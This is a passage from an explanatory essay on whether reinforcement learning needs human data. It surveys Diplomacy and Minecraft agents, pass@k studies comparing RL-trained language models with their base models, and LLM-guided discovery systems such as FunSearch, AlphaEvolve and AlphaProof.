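Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. All players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, and nobody can win without some cooperation. AI researchers mostly study the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

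In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. They first used a version with only two players, France and Austria. In one position, only two combinations of Austrian orders would dislodge a key French unit, and random guessing would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore searched by taking a promising combination and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. This raised its rating from 927 to 1,023, while trying random combinations raised it only to 956. In 26 games against top human players, DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Human data can therefore be unnecessary even when the number of possible actions is huge, if the learner has a good way to search them.

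The results were different in full seven-player Diplomacy, where equally good players would average 14.3% each. A single DORA scored a mediocre 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games. A single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA, so DORA did better when most of the other players were copies of itself.

The likely reason is a difference in conventions. If two players want to attack a third, they have to agree on whose unit attacks and whose supports it, and the support fails unless the orders match exactly. Either arrangement works if both players expect it. Self-play settles on some conventions, but nothing leads it to the ones people use. Even two training runs of DORA that differed only in their random seeds appeared to settle on different conventions. A single agent from one run scored between 3% and 8% against six from the other.

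In the later paper *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues point out that more computing cannot solve this problem. An agent that learned from scratch to cooperate through free conversation would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned through self-play with a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated people, the same kind of penalty developers use in RL on language models. It planned for a range of other players, from some who played very much like humans to others more intent on winning, and its own play was much like that of the latter.

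DORA and two versions of Diplodocus played in a set of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who did not know which player was the AI. Among the 43 human and AI players who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it scored much higher than DORA.

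Starting from human play was not enough either. In a separate test among AI agents, an agent that started from human play and then trained without the penalty scored 15%, close to DORA's 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. RL had gradually moved the unpenalized agent away from human conventions.

Diplomacy is therefore an exception to Patel's suggestion that human data stops helping much at a large enough scale. When the other players are people, an agent has to predict what they will do to predict what will happen. It could also learn to do this by playing with people, which would count as experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, but it could play far fewer games with people than against itself.

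### Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make tools, mine stone, smelt iron and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) pretrained a model on videos of people playing, much as language models are pretrained on text.

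Online videos do not record which keys the player pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse, and trained a network on about 2,000 hours of this play to infer the actions from the video. The network labelled another 70,000 hours from the internet, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play. The researchers then trained the second network with RL, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

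RL from random weights received almost no reward. The program used an ordinary keyboard and mouse and chose an action 20 times a second. Cutting a log took 60 attacks in a row, so a policy that attacked half the time at random would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries. RL after imitation of the full set of videos progressed to making furnaces but never smelted iron, probably because the imitating network hardly ever did so. With extra training on early-game videos before RL, the network obtained diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for human players given the same goal were 15% and 12%.

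As in StarCraft, a penalty for departing from the imitating policy was essential. Without it, the program learned to cut wood and make simple items, then stopped progressing. Baker and colleagues think it forgot the later skills before it got far enough to be rewarded for them.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues then obtained diamonds without human data in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025). Their algorithm, DreamerV3, learns to predict what it will see and what reward it will get after each action, and uses these predictions to practise choosing actions. Each agent trained for nine days on one graphics processor, and all of them found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. VPT's pretraining had taken nine days on 720 processors, and its RL stage used about 140 times as many frames of play as DreamerV3 used steps.

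DreamerV3 had an easier task, so these results do not show that learning from scratch is better in Minecraft. It used a simpler set of controls, and the researchers changed how blocks break because an agent that picks actions at random struggles to hold a key down. This removed much of the difficulty that had made RL from random weights fail in Baker and colleagues' experiment. DreamerV3's episodes were also three times as long, and its goal was to get a diamond rather than a diamond pickaxe.

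DreamerV3, however, suggests another way to get one of pretraining's main benefits, which is having something to learn from at every step, even without a reward. DreamerV3 got this from its own experience rather than human text, by learning to reconstruct what it saw, and most of its performance depended on it. Hafner and colleagues suggest that later agents could also learn about the world from internet videos.

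### Conditions for learning without human data

Karpathy's objection that Go is too simple and closed leaves open which of its features matter, and the other games help to identify them.

A program can simulate Go perfectly. AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules, so it could test hundreds of continuations before each move without risk. AlphaStar had information about only part of the game and no accurate model of the rest, so it did not search this way. DreamerV3 shows that a learner can sometimes build its own simulator, but the 100 million steps it needed would be slow and expensive with a physical robot.

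The reward matters as much as the rules. Self-play gave AlphaZero early wins in chess, but the all-or-nothing puzzles that Shen and colleagues used didn't provide similar early successes. DreamerV3 had early successes because it received rewards for 12 items on the way to a diamond. People had to know the route to the diamond to set those rewards, even though they never demonstrated it.

Many tasks outside games lack at least one of these advantages. Nobody can run a company a million times to see which decisions work, and business negotiations depend on conventions much as Diplomacy does. Karpathy is therefore right that AlphaZero's success does not show that learning from scratch would work in general. But his objection is about how hard it is to begin without human data, not about whether a system that begins with human data will end up weaker, as the match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo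 Master suggests for Go.

Some of the researchers who had removed human data from Minecraft later returned to it for practical reasons. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned the diamond task from 2,500 hours of recorded human play without practising in the game. It did its RL inside a simulator learned from the recordings. The researchers imposed this restriction because, they argue, letting a half-trained system practise is often unsafe or impractical, as with robots.

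## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the pretrained model

In games, researchers could compare programs trained with and without human data. For language models, they usually compare a model after RL with its base model. If RL only helps a model find answers that its base model could already produce, the base model may limit what RL can achieve.

### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

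pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large k to estimate which problems a base model can already solve, even if it rarely solves them on a single attempt.

Pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over many problems, so the ranking of two models can change as k grows. Suppose a base model has a 2% success rate on each of 100 problems. After RL, it succeeds 90% of the time on 80 of them and never on the other 20. RL has then raised the score for one attempt per problem from 2% to 72%, but lowered the score for 256 attempts from 99.4% to 80%.

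### Where the base model overtakes

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They compared the models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The RL-trained versions did better at small k, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128.

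The researchers also trained a Qwen base model with 7 billion weights themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training:

| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another RL-trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its base model solved the same 19 and four others. For two of these problems, the researchers calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that those solutions resembled ones the base model was already likely to write. They concluded that RL made good solutions more frequent without adding fundamentally new reasoning.

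Yue and colleagues call the pretrained prior a "double-edged sword". It gets RL past the cold start. But attempts that depart far from the prior are usually nonsense and fail, so training keeps strengthening attempts close to what the base model already does. This is a possible mechanism for the weaker version of the ceiling claim.

However, these models were far from the supposed limit. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, every trained model's pass@1 on the test problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

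Small models can also exceed the limits of their base models by learning from stronger ones. A Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) tested. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with RL on a base model, so this result does not show where new reasoning originally comes from.

### Longer training

Perhaps these RL runs were too short. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers introduced ProRL, a method for much longer training, and reported that it expanded the range of problems a model could solve. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of ProRL that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 3,000 steps.

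ProRL penalizes the model for departing from a reference model, but periodically replaces the reference with the current model, so the model can move further from its starting point. According to the formula for penalized RL, five rounds of training with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one round with β = 0.02, if each round reached its best policy.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on *BroRL*, tested ProRL's model on 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Luck affects these counts because a model may miss a very rare solution. But luck alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses, and here the losses were more than three times as common.

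The results varied by task. In a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the trained model both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. In a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised accuracy from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40% of the problems and the trained model 30%. On three other tasks, the trained model still solved more problems at the largest number of attempts shown.

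The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment does not measure what long RL would add to a base model. The losses were also smaller in larger models. Two RL-trained models with 14 billion weights both lost 23 questions, while one gained 8 and the other gained 16.

### How RL loses rare solutions

RL trains a model on a small group of attempts at each problem. If the model finds a certain solution 0.5% of the time, that solution will be missing from 92% of groups of 16 attempts (0.995¹⁶). Training makes the successful attempts in a group more probable. Since probabilities must add up to 1, other solutions can become less probable, even if they are correct.

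*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur mostly on problems the base model rarely solves. It proposes training normally on problems the base model solves often enough, and keeping the policy close to the base model on the rest. In a test with 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary RL lost.

RL can also narrow a model's answers without making its wording more uniform. Wu and colleagues found that some RL-trained models became less certain about each next token but produced fewer different final answers. Yue and colleagues tried to restore variety by sampling more randomly from a trained model. This helped a little, but the base model still did better when both models had many attempts at each problem.

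The narrowing depends partly on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained the same mathematical base model on the same problems, once by RL and once by imitating sample solutions. On one test, the RL version scored higher with a single attempt (41% to 36%), but the imitation version scored higher with 256 attempts (67% to 55%).

Liu and colleagues tried to solve the problem with larger groups. In a group of 512 attempts, the solution with a 0.5% success rate would be missing only 8% of the time. They proved that, for a simplified single update, the harm from solutions missing from the group shrinks as the group grows. They also continued training ProRL's model, which had stopped improving. Another 134 hours with groups of 16 raised its average mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0, while 123 hours with groups of 512 raised it to 62.9. The gain is small and does not show whether the model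 could solve more problems at large k.

### New combinations of known skills

RL could take a model beyond its base model without teaching it new steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. Its chance of a complete solution is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But it solves two-step problems 4% of the time, so 16 attempts at one include a success about half the time. If practice on the easier problems raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

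Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that change strings of characters. For example, one function might reverse a string and another repeat its last letter. The model first learned the individual functions through next-token training. RL then rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the output of another.

The model learned combinations it had not seen, including some with more functions than any in its RL training. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data did not have these effects. RL on individual functions was not enough either, as Yuan and colleagues explain in a post about the work; the model had to practise at least simple combinations.

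Other researchers have not always been able to repeat this success. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if it had already seen examples of two-problem chains. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% with RL alone. Examples of combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%.

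Qu's tests on models that had mastered every component skill suggest why the results differ. Before RL, none of the three models solved any of 150 problems that combined two skills, even with 64 attempts at each. After RL, two of them still solved none, while the third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, solved 48% with one attempt at each. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, which was apparently enough for RL to build on.

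The method also works on larger models with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary RL, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%. But Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) point out in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse learning to combine skills with learning to carry on for longer. Success on longer chains could reflect either.

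RL has had less success with problems that need a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL improved mathematical skills when models practised them separately, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects and could combine features it had learned separately, but it failed almost completely when the objects had to move in a qualitatively new way, such as a perfectly repeating path.

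### Experiments that control pretraining

Researchers rarely know whether a skill was already in an ordinary language model's pretraining text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by generating all the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations each. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

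On problems of the length used in pretraining, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On longer problems, RL could raise pass@128 by up to 42 points. RL worked best when the training problems were slightly longer than those in pretraining (11 to 14 operations) and the base model could sometimes solve them. Much harder problems produced too few correct solutions for RL to reinforce.

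The researchers also varied how often a new setting appeared in pretraining, such as a school instead of a zoo. When none or 0.1% of the pretraining data used the new setting, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. When 1% did, RL could extend the skills to problems with 20 operations, even though that 1% contained only the simplest problems.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used an artificial language with 20 symbols so that they could check every step. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". In pretraining, the model saw these rules applied one at a time. In RL, it had to reduce a string to a single target symbol and received a reward only for reaching it.

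Each answer could contain at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems step by step, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model solved some of them within 16 attempts. It had found valid shortcuts and reused them on new problems.

In one comparison, training the model to imitate only its own successful attempts improved it faster than RL at first, but the gains then levelled off. When an attempt succeeded by luck despite an invalid step, the model learned to copy that step too. RL also used failed attempts, so it made steps less likely when they were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

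Pretraining still affected how many shortcuts RL found. Two sets of pretraining data had the same overall proportion of simplifying steps, but in one the steps more often followed one another, and RL found many more shortcuts after pretraining on that set. The base model therefore needed some training on consecutive simplifying steps, but not on the shortcuts themselves.

In a similar experiment, Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, simplified logic circuits. Before RL, it rarely solved problems that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly applied one shortcut that the training problems had never required.

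These are good examples of new procedures, but the length limit exaggerates the difference. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. RL gave it a much shorter method, which is useful but does not prove that it could not have solved the problems without RL.

### What pass@k can miss

At large k, a model can get credit for guessing. On the AIME, where a random guess is right once in a thousand tries, guessing alone would give a pass@1,024 of 64% and a pass@8,192 of over 99.9%. This affects one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, in which ProRL's starting model solved 93% of the 2024 AIME within 8,192 attempts and the trained model solved 83%. The starting model may have scored higher because it had more ways of reasoning correctly, or only because it guessed a wider variety of numbers.

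Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such school mathematics problems and on five of six from the AIME. They also found the same crossing pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore does not explain their whole result, but they checked few problems by hand.

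*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* revisits the pass@k experiments, this time requiring correct reasoning, and concludes that RL can extend what a model is able to solve. The size of the gain can depend heavily on the starting conditions. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), which used 50 hard problems with 192 attempts each, RL raised the number solved with valid reasoning from 5 to 26. But the original model solved 25 when it was allowed to think at length before answering, so much of what RL appeared to add was already available in that mode.

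A lack of successes can also be misleading. In *PRISM* (2026), RL gradually taught a model to solve programming problems it had failed in all 16 attempts beforehand. But a model with a 4% success rate would fail 16 times in a row about half the time. Failing 1,024 times in a row is much stronger evidence of inability, since it makes a success rate above about 0.3% unlikely.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as all the problems it could solve at least once given unlimited attempts. This definition would make it meaningless to ask whether RL goes beyond the pretrained model. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so even an untrained network could write any proof that fits within its length limit, and RL could never add anything.

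The number of attempts has to be realistic. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts, using 10,000 tokens for each, generates about 10 billion tokens for every success. Someone also needs a reliable way to recognize the one correct answer. A model that succeeds half the time is far more useful, even if both can technically solve the problem.

### The evidence in 2026

Recent studies still find that RL often makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after RL. The base model also solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But after progress seemed to have stopped, another 2,000 steps of RL raised accuracy from 30% to 41%.

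*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared models before and after RL on physics problems, giving each model eight attempts per problem. The original models solved 85% of the problems that the RL-trained models solved, and the RL-trained models solved 83% of the problems that the original models solved. In two thirds of the cases where only one model succeeded, the other had left at least one attempt unfinished. Some of the apparent differences in knowledge may therefore come from models running out of space to finish their answers.

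RL probably cannot give a model many facts beyond those already in its weights. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL made models much better at recalling facts in a few attempts, but that their lead over the same models before RL narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. A model can work out a new combination of mathematical steps, but it needs more information to find an unknown person's birthplace.

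The training that comes before RL may also explain some of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues found that RL broadened the range of solutions when they applied it directly to models saved during pretraining, and narrowed it only when they had first trained the models on sample answers. Yue and colleagues saw narrowing even without that stage, so the stage cannot be the only cause of narrowing.

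Choosing better training problems may help more than training for longer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RL suffers from a cold start on the problems that most require new reasoning, and that a curriculum can overcome this. This agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who got the largest gains from problems just beyond what the base model had practised.

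Most of this evidence comes from models with no more than 32 billion weights. Companies with the strongest models generally do not release the base models, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparisons on them. The results therefore do not show how far RL can go beyond the pretrained model with the much larger models and training budgets of 2026.

### New abilities and the ceiling claim

A convincing example of a new ability would be solving a type of problem that the base model fails even with plenty of room to reason, a suitable prompt and thousands of attempts. After RL, the model should solve new problems of that type in a few attempts, using valid reasoning. The ability can be new even if it consists of familiar steps, as when a student who knows the rules of algebra learns to construct a proof.

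By this standard, the controlled experiments are good evidence that RL can create new abilities, although length limits in some of them leave room for doubt. The experiments count against the idea that an RL-trained model can never do more than its base model could achieve in a practical number of attempts. They also show that RL depends heavily on what the base model already knows, especially when no easier problems are available.

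The loss of rare solutions gives some support to the weaker ceiling claim, since a model might discard an approach that would eventually have worked better. But these studies do not include a model trained without human data, so they cannot show that such a model would end up stronger. It could also lose rare solutions if it used the same RL algorithm, because it too would reinforce the solutions it found first.

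A base model can also go beyond human knowledge by combining ideas in ways that no person has written down. RL could therefore lead to discoveries even if it only made the model's rare successes more common. For example, if a base model produces a correct proof of an open problem once in a million attempts, and a verifier can identify the proof, the system has found something that people did not know.

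## How search with a pretrained model produces discoveries

Most systems that use a pretrained model for discovery build on partial successes instead of making every attempt independently. They repeat four steps:

1. The model proposes candidate solutions, usually in the form of computer programs.
2. A verifier tests each candidate and gives it a score.
3. A database keeps the candidates with the best scores.
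4. The model receives a few of these in its next prompt and tries to improve on them.

Every proposal comes from the model's prior, but the search can produce a program that the model would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose a solution needs 15 separate improvements to a program, and one proposal in 1,000 makes the next improvement. The chance of making all 15 at once is (1/1,000)¹⁵, or one in 10⁴⁵. If the database keeps each improvement, the search needs about 15 × 1,000 = 15,000 proposals. This assumes that each improvement raises the score by itself, since otherwise the verifier could not detect it.

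In the first round, the prompt contains a program that a person wrote, but in later rounds it contains programs that exist nowhere in the model's training data. A program's output can also be new, because nobody knows what it will be until a computer runs the program.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, and tested it on the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest cap set, which is a collection of points with no three in a line, where lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. In the eight-dimensional version, each point is a list of eight digits, all 0, 1 or 2. There are only 3⁸ = 6,561 points, but *X-evolve* (2025) estimates that there are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of them.

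The researchers wrote a short program that adds points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The model only had to write the function that sets the priorities. The search began with a function that gave every point the same priority. Each later prompt contained two earlier functions, with the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third for the model to complete. To preserve variety, FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it deleted the less successful half of the populations and restarted each from a good program in one of the remaining populations.

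FunSearch used Codey, a Google model trained on code, without changing its weights. With about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496, though only 4 of 140 runs found it.

People contributed more to a second result, which concerns how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. The set has roughly Cⁿ points in n dimensions, and the best proven lower bound on C was 2.2180 before FunSearch raised it to 2.2184. The researchers then read FunSearch's program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry. FunSearch then raised the bound to 2.2202, so about four fifths of the total gain came after people had interpreted the first result. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the 2.2202 bound as the largest improvement in 20 years. *X-evolve* has since reached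 2.2203, still far from the proven upper bound of 2.756.

FunSearch also improved on a common human rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, which is to put each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch started from this rule and found one that uses the fullest bin only if the item nearly fills it, and otherwise leaves a larger gap for later items. In a test with 100,000 items, the old rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the new one used 0.03% more.

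### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from functions of 10 to 20 lines to programs of several hundred lines. It combines two Google models, a fast one that generates many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally generates better ideas. Their prompts can include earlier programs, scores, instructions and research papers. The models output edits to the current program, and the verifier tests the new version on easy cases before it spends time on hard ones. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions.

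AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, which include ordinary numbers. People already knew methods with fewer than 49, but those could not be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

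The models started with a standard numerical search program and improved it through 15 successive edits, for example by adding random noise and by favouring solutions made of whole and half numbers. The improved program, rather than the models themselves, then found the method that uses 48 multiplications.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix multiplication sizes tested and improved on it for 14. Novikov and colleagues also tested it on more than 50 open problems from other parts of mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases, many of which probably cannot be improved, and beat it in about 20%. Most of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, up from 592.

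AlphaEvolve also made a program used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of successors to the models it uses.

Other researchers have since reproduced the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems using open-weight models. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an AlphaEvolve-style search to study how many ones a matrix can contain without forming a forbidden pattern.

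### AlphaProof

AlphaProof also trains its network on what the search finds. Its verifier is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe pretraining a network with 3 billion weights on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then training it to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

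RL needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language. It made several translations of each, for a total of 80 million. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them. The network suggested steps, a tree search explored them, and Lean rejected any that were invalid. Successful proofs and disproofs became training data. This process generated the 100 million proofs that Silver and Sutton cite. A tenth of the data in RL still came from the human-written library.

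AlphaProof can also train on variants of a hard problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of them, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then runs RL on these variants and the original together, using them as a curriculum for that one problem. The table shows how many problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing. A TPU is a Google chip for AI, and the Putnam is a mathematics competition for undergraduates.

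| Method and average computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems (no geometry) | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants clearly helped, but even the smaller amount of training used 100 times as much compute as the longest search, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of extra compute.

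At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after experts translated them into Lean. One was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers to each, and AlphaProof ruled out most of the wrong ones.

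AlphaProof found proofs it had not seen, but it added no new theorems to mathematics because people already knew how to solve these problems. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematicians also have to invent new ones.

### Changing the weights during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve the programs in the prompt but leave the model unchanged. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) compares this to a student who keeps trying but never absorbs the ideas behind the assignment. Its method, TTT-Discover, runs RL on the one problem it is trying to solve. At each of 50 steps, it selects eight starting solutions, mostly ones that have led to good results, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve each. TTT-Discover then updates the model's weights before the next 512 attempts.

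Ordinary RL is a poor fit for this purpose because it maximizes the average reward, and a discovery needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover instead maximizes

J = log E[exp(b · R)]

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and b controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose a cautious policy always scores 0.5, while a risky one scores 1 once in 100 attempts and 0 otherwise. Ordinary RL prefers the cautious policy, with an average of 0.5 against 0.01. With b = 20, J is 10 for the cautious policy and about 15.4 for the risky one, so training moves towards the risky one. This counteracts the tendency of RL to lose rare solutions.

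One test was a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The solver splits the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B, and for each k counts the pairs in which the number from A exceeds the number from B by k. The aim is to keep the largest count as small as possible relative to n. In another problem, the solver chooses a probability distribution on an interval of length one half. The aim is to make the highest peak in the distribution of the sum of two independent draws as low as possible. In an engineering test, the model had to speed up a program for a graphics processor. Lower numbers are better in every column.

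| Method | Erdős problem | Peak of the sum | Running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 4,531 |
| AlphaEvolve, best version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b, fixed weights, 25,600 independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 9,220 |
| TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | not reported |
| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 2,198 |

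TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, set a new record on all three, for about $500 per run. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts by the same model also beat AlphaEvolve, so that record alone is weak evidence that changing the weights helps. TTT-Discover's advantage over independent attempts is much larger on the processor program. But those attempts started from scratch, while TTT-Discover could build on earlier solutions, so some of its advantage may come from the search rather than the weight changes.

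Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report that TTT-Discover fell slightly short of AlphaEvolve on a related problem about sums, and did no better than the best human entry on another processor program. *CURIO* (2026) adds a form of curiosity to this kind of training. It gives the model an extra learning signal based on errors in predicting what follows its choices, but only where it picked a token outside its most likely few. This is meant to stop the prior from narrowing the search.

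### How much the pretrained model contributes

Researchers can measure the value of the prior by replacing the model and keeping the rest of the loop. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that FunSearch's researchers could not find the same cap set solutions with random changes to programs or with a conventional logic solver. A random change usually breaks a program, and designing useful changes by hand requires knowledge of the problem. A model trained on code already makes many changes that run and occasionally help.

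*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* reports that a different language model did not find the same solutions either. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the choice of model did not affect their results much, provided the model had trained on enough code. Codey's training apparently had nothing specifically to do with cap sets. Codey probably contributed mainly a general knowledge of how people write programs, and the search supplied what was specific to the problem.

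Later systems gained more from better models. AlphaEvolve did worse at matrix multiplication when Novikov and colleagues replaced its mix of models with a single small one. In TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b beat the human record on the Erdős problem, while the smaller Qwen model did not match that record with the same training settings. Stronger pretrained models therefore led to better discoveries, although the models may also have differed in their training after pretraining.

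The model's prior was not enough without selection. AlphaEvolve's results got worse when Novikov and colleagues gave its models the same initial program every time. In *DeltaEvolve* (2026), the verifier helped mainly by selecting good programs for the model to build on, and hardly at all by providing their scores. Hiding the scores from the model made little difference as long as the prompt contained the best programs, but performance collapsed when the prompt contained randomly chosen programs, even with their scores visible.

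These experiments support the substitute claim, because the loop worked much better when a pretrained model proposed the changes than when the changes were random. They provide less evidence about the ceiling claim, because none of them included a strong learner trained without human data.

### Discovery from scratch with AlphaTensor

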